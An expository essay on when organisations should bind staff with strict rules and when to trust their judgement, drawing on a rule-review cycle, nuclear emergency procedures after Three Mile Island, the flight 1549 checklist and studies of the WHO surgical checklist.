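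Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, looked for both models in a Dutch air force squadron of 55 people. They interviewed 12 members and collected 33 situations in which safety, productivity, building expertise or compliance conflicted with one another. For example, requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks and a lot of paperwork, so staff submitted a one-page summary of all the necessary information. The rules allowed this, and the researchers judged that it greatly improved productivity.

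Staff passed such routines on informally. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had tested them for new risks or recommended them to other units, and they attribute this to the air force's top-down approach to rules. They had chosen the squadron because they expected it to be inventive, so other units may have fewer good routines. The secrecy is a problem for both models, because a manager who punishes every departure from the rules will not hear about the useful or dangerous ones, and experts who adapt rules in private may be wrong without finding out.

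An organisation can use both models for different rules. Provan and Rae (2019) list several purposes of rules, including setting hard boundaries, guiding high-risk work, coordinating people and giving staff a resource. Staff should not adapt the laboratory robot's lockout rule, because it is a boundary. A guide to finding out why the robot stopped is a resource, so a technician who already knows the reason can skip most of it.

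### A cycle for reviewing rules

In the second part of their work, *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys propose a way to combine the two models. Hale and colleagues later set out its nine steps:

1. Monitor how people use the rules and give them feedback.
2. Evaluate how well the rules work, including errors, violations and exceptions.
3. Enforce the good rules.
4. Carry out the rules and deal with exceptions.
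5. Redesign or scrap bad and superfluous rules.
6. Analyse the activity and its risks, and decide which controls need a rule.
7. Write the rules.
8. Test and approve them, and store them where the organisation can find them.
9. Train people to use and adapt them.

An organisation starts at step 1 if it already has rules and at step 6 if the activity is new. Step 2 is important because it determines whether managers should enforce a rule or change it. When someone breaks a rule, they have to find out whether the problem is the rule or the person. The people who follow the rules should take part in this evaluation and in most of the redesign. Hale and colleagues consider their involvement especially important for professionals such as doctors and pilots, who are used to devising their own routines and tend to resist rules from people who know the work only superficially.

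A detailed rule from an outside authority breaks the cycle because the company cannot scrap it when it works badly. Staff may then follow the letter of the rule and stop thinking about the risk.

Hale and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of detail. A goal, such as "drive safely", leaves the method open. A process rule tells people how to arrive at a method, for example by assessing the risks before any new task. An action rule specifies the behaviour, such as wearing an approved hard hat on a building site. Goals and process rules have fewer exceptions, but someone has to turn them into actions, which takes time, motivation, competence and authority. Small firms often lack these and ask for clear, simple rules. The Netherlands has tried a compromise in which employers, unions and professional bodies write catalogues of detailed rules for their own industry, and government inspectors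 approve and enforce them.

Hale and Borys proposed the cycle as something to be tested in the field. Their proposal is well argued, but the research they reviewed is better evidence of what goes wrong without such a cycle than of how well this one works.

### Nuclear emergencies after Three Mile Island

Before 1979, nuclear plants had strict emergency procedures, but operators had to make a difficult judgement to choose the right one. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the industry generally wrote one procedure for each single fault that the designers had analysed in the plant's safety report, so operators had to identify the fault first. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, adds that even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment named in the procedure was out of order.

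On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators believed the valve had closed. They misread another instrument as showing too much water in the reactor system, so they cut back the emergency water supply. Part of the reactor core melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that mechanical faults started it and human errors made it much worse.

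The industry then developed procedures based on symptoms. Operators check a few functions that keep the reactor safe, such as core cooling, and restore any that are failing without first diagnosing what broke. If the core is getting too hot, they get water to it before looking for a leak.

The IAEA explains that good procedures guide staff from the start of any event, so staff need not spend time diagnosing it or rely on memorised responses. The procedures also direct attention to the few readings that matter most when dozens of alarms go off at once. They can cover combinations of faults that nobody analysed in advance, because many faults threaten the same few functions.

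Operators still needed to do some diagnosis. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an American technical report, concluded that the new approach could work in theory but warned that very different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators might respond in a way that suits one accident but does little about the other. The report therefore developed methods for tracing possible accidents step by step, and what the operators would do at each point, before a plant relies on the procedure.

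After the change, operators still had to follow the procedure closely, but it depended much less on a theory about the cause and more on readings they could usually take from their instruments. Anyone writing a strict rule should check that the people who must follow it can recognise when it applies in the time they have.

### The checklist on US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds shortly after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The pilots landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries (NTSB, 2010).

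According to FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the captain turned on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, before anyone had opened a checklist. He then took over the controls and told the first officer to get out the checklist for losing both engines. The first officer began the first of its three parts, but the pilots never finished the checklist. The aircraft had climbed to only about 3,000 feet. It was flying too slowly for the best chance of restarting the engines and was too low to reach the right speed by diving.

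The NTSB's conclusions in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) support both the use of the checklist and the captain's departure from its order. The checklist did not fully apply, but it was the closest one in the handbook, and the airline's procedures called for using it. Starting the auxiliary power unit out of order improved the outcome because it kept the main electrical supply going, which preserved the automatic flight protections, including one against stalling.

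By following the checklist, the first officer also lost 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that were too badly damaged for any pilot to restart. In its recommendation letter, the NTSB (2010) called it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose complex engine problems. It found that the pilots would not have wasted this time if the control system had been able to report the engines' condition.

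The NTSB wanted manufacturers to write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, and airlines to adopt it. It also saw value in training pilots for this emergency, so they could practise making decisions and choosing which tasks to drop. It did not conclude that pilots should rely more on their own judgement and less on checklists. In terms of Hale and Borys's cycle, the investigators treated the captain's action as an exception that should lead to a better rule.

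Investigators found other faults that testing might have revealed earlier. The checklist's section on landing on water was inconsistent with a separate checklist for water landings. Airbus had also set precise targets for landing on water, including without engine power, but nobody had evaluated whether pilots could meet all of them, and the NTSB thought it unlikely that they could.

A single accident with a good outcome cannot show that it is usually safe to depart from a checklist. The captain had trouble keeping to his intended speed, partly because of stress and a high workload, which contributed to the damage when the aircraft hit the water. The passengers were also lucky that the aircraft carried rafts the flight did not require and that rescuers were close by. But the benefit of the auxiliary power unit did not depend on luck, since the investigators knew which systems it had kept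 running.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Pilots used checklists for decades before most surgeons did. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, which researchers condensed into a checklist of 19 items. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items are simple, such as confirming the patient's identity, asking about allergies and counting the sponges.

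Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to Canada. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11.0% to 7.0%.

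These results led hospitals around the world to adopt the checklist. In Ontario, the provincial government required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after the checklist was introduced at each of 101 hospitals, excluding the time around the change.

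| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Who took part | Chosen pilot sites with a local leader | Nearly all hospitals that perform surgery |

The Ontario result is statistically compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have saved some lives. But even a 20% fall is much smaller than the near-halving in the first study.

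Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. About 61% of the Ontario operations were on people who went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the 2009 study, and such patients seldom die. In the 2009 study, deaths fell significantly only in the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four richer ones they went from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. Ontario's hospitals probably had less to gain. However, complications also fell significantly in the 2009 study's richer hospitals, but not in Ontario.

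Another explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the form without properly doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) describes an editorial in which the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape doubted such figures. Even an accurate figure would show little about how carefully a team went through the items, just as a record of approval prompts does not show whether an engineer read the commands.

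Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77% among those patients but not among the others. Teams may well have skipped items when the patient was already in danger, so the difference is weaker evidence for using the checklist properly than it appears. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the poor result among the other patients.

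Hospitals in the 2009 study and in Ontario also adopted the checklist differently. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local leader, received information about its own weaknesses and fitted the checklist into its routine. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which may have prevented many infections. In Ontario, the government did not require formal team training, and hospitals introduced the checklist in their own ways.

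But the explanation is incomplete. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 used some special programme or training, and those that adopted the checklist early, perhaps out of enthusiasm, did no better than the rest. The type of checklist also made little difference, though only nine hospitals are known to have written their own. Rewording a checklist may therefore matter much less than changing the work around it, as the three hospitals did with antibiotics.

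The first study may also have overstated the effect. It had no control group, and people sometimes work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not explain the improvement, but the staff knew about the study even when no observer was present. At one hospital, teams were taking all six tracked safety measures for 94% of patients before the checklist was introduced, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The fall might be due to better teamwork, which the researchers could not measure, or to something unrelated to the checklist.

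Later results are mixed, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies. Scotland had much better results than Ontario. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study of all Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014, which linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better health care in general probably does not explain the fall. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and its effect is hard to separate from the rest of the programme's.

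Haynes and several colleagues from the first study had come to see the checklist as a change in how teams behave, so they helped design a twelve-part programme in South Carolina. According to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, hospitals joined voluntarily, and each formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. Overall, the evidence suggests that a good checklist can help where staff change how they work, and that a government cannot bring about that change just by counting completed forms.

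### When to bind staff and when to trust them

Hale and colleagues draw on earlier research to postulate how time, novelty, skill and teamwork affect the choice between strict rules and discretion. The accidents and surgical studies suggest that reversibility and feedback also affect it.

| Condition | Favours a strict rule | Favours discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Staff must act within seconds | Staff can think or ask someone |
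| Reversibility | The next step is hard to undo | Staff can correct a mistake |
| Novelty | Experts have analysed the situation | Nobody foresaw the situation |
| Skill | Staff are new or rarely do the task | Staff have long practice |
| Feedback | Results appear late or not at all | Staff soon see whether an action works |
| Teamwork | Several people must predict each other | One person works alone |

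These conditions can conflict. Flight 1549 had too little time for much discretion, but the situation was too unusual for a rule to fit well. The captain had enough experience to take one useful step from memory, but an airline cannot count on that from every crew. The symptom-based nuclear procedures are one way to resolve this conflict, because experts can decide in advance which functions to protect even if they cannot predict what will threaten them.

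**Skill is a weaker reason for discretion than professionals tend to think.** Before the eight hospitals introduced the checklist, their teams took all six basic safety measures for only 34.2% of patients. The teams were trained surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists, and most of the steps they missed were not difficult. An expert's judgement is most valuable when something unusual happens. For a step that is the same in every operation, she mainly needs a reminder, which limits her freedom very little.

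The three pauses in the surgical checklist each come just before mistakes become harder to correct. A surgeon can easily change the plan before the first cut, and a nurse can look for a missing sponge while the patient is still in the room. But "stop and check" is a good rule only if stopping is safe. The pilots over New York could not pause, and the time they spent on the engines left them less time to prepare to land.

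People need feedback during an event to see whether their actions are working. The first officer could not tell that the engines were beyond repair, and the remote assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin may not have been able to see enough either. Over months and years, people also need to learn how their decisions turned out. A surgeon who never hears about an infection that began after the patient went home may become more confident without becoming better. Before giving such staff more discretion, an organisation should arrange for them to get this information.

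Even a strict rule usually needs a way to handle exceptions. An organisation can state who may depart from the rule and when, require them to report it soon afterwards, and not punish them if the decision was reasonable. Colleagues can then judge whether the departure was a mistake or whether the rule needs to change. Some rules should have no exceptions, but only if people who know the work have looked for cases in which following the rule would be dangerous and found none.
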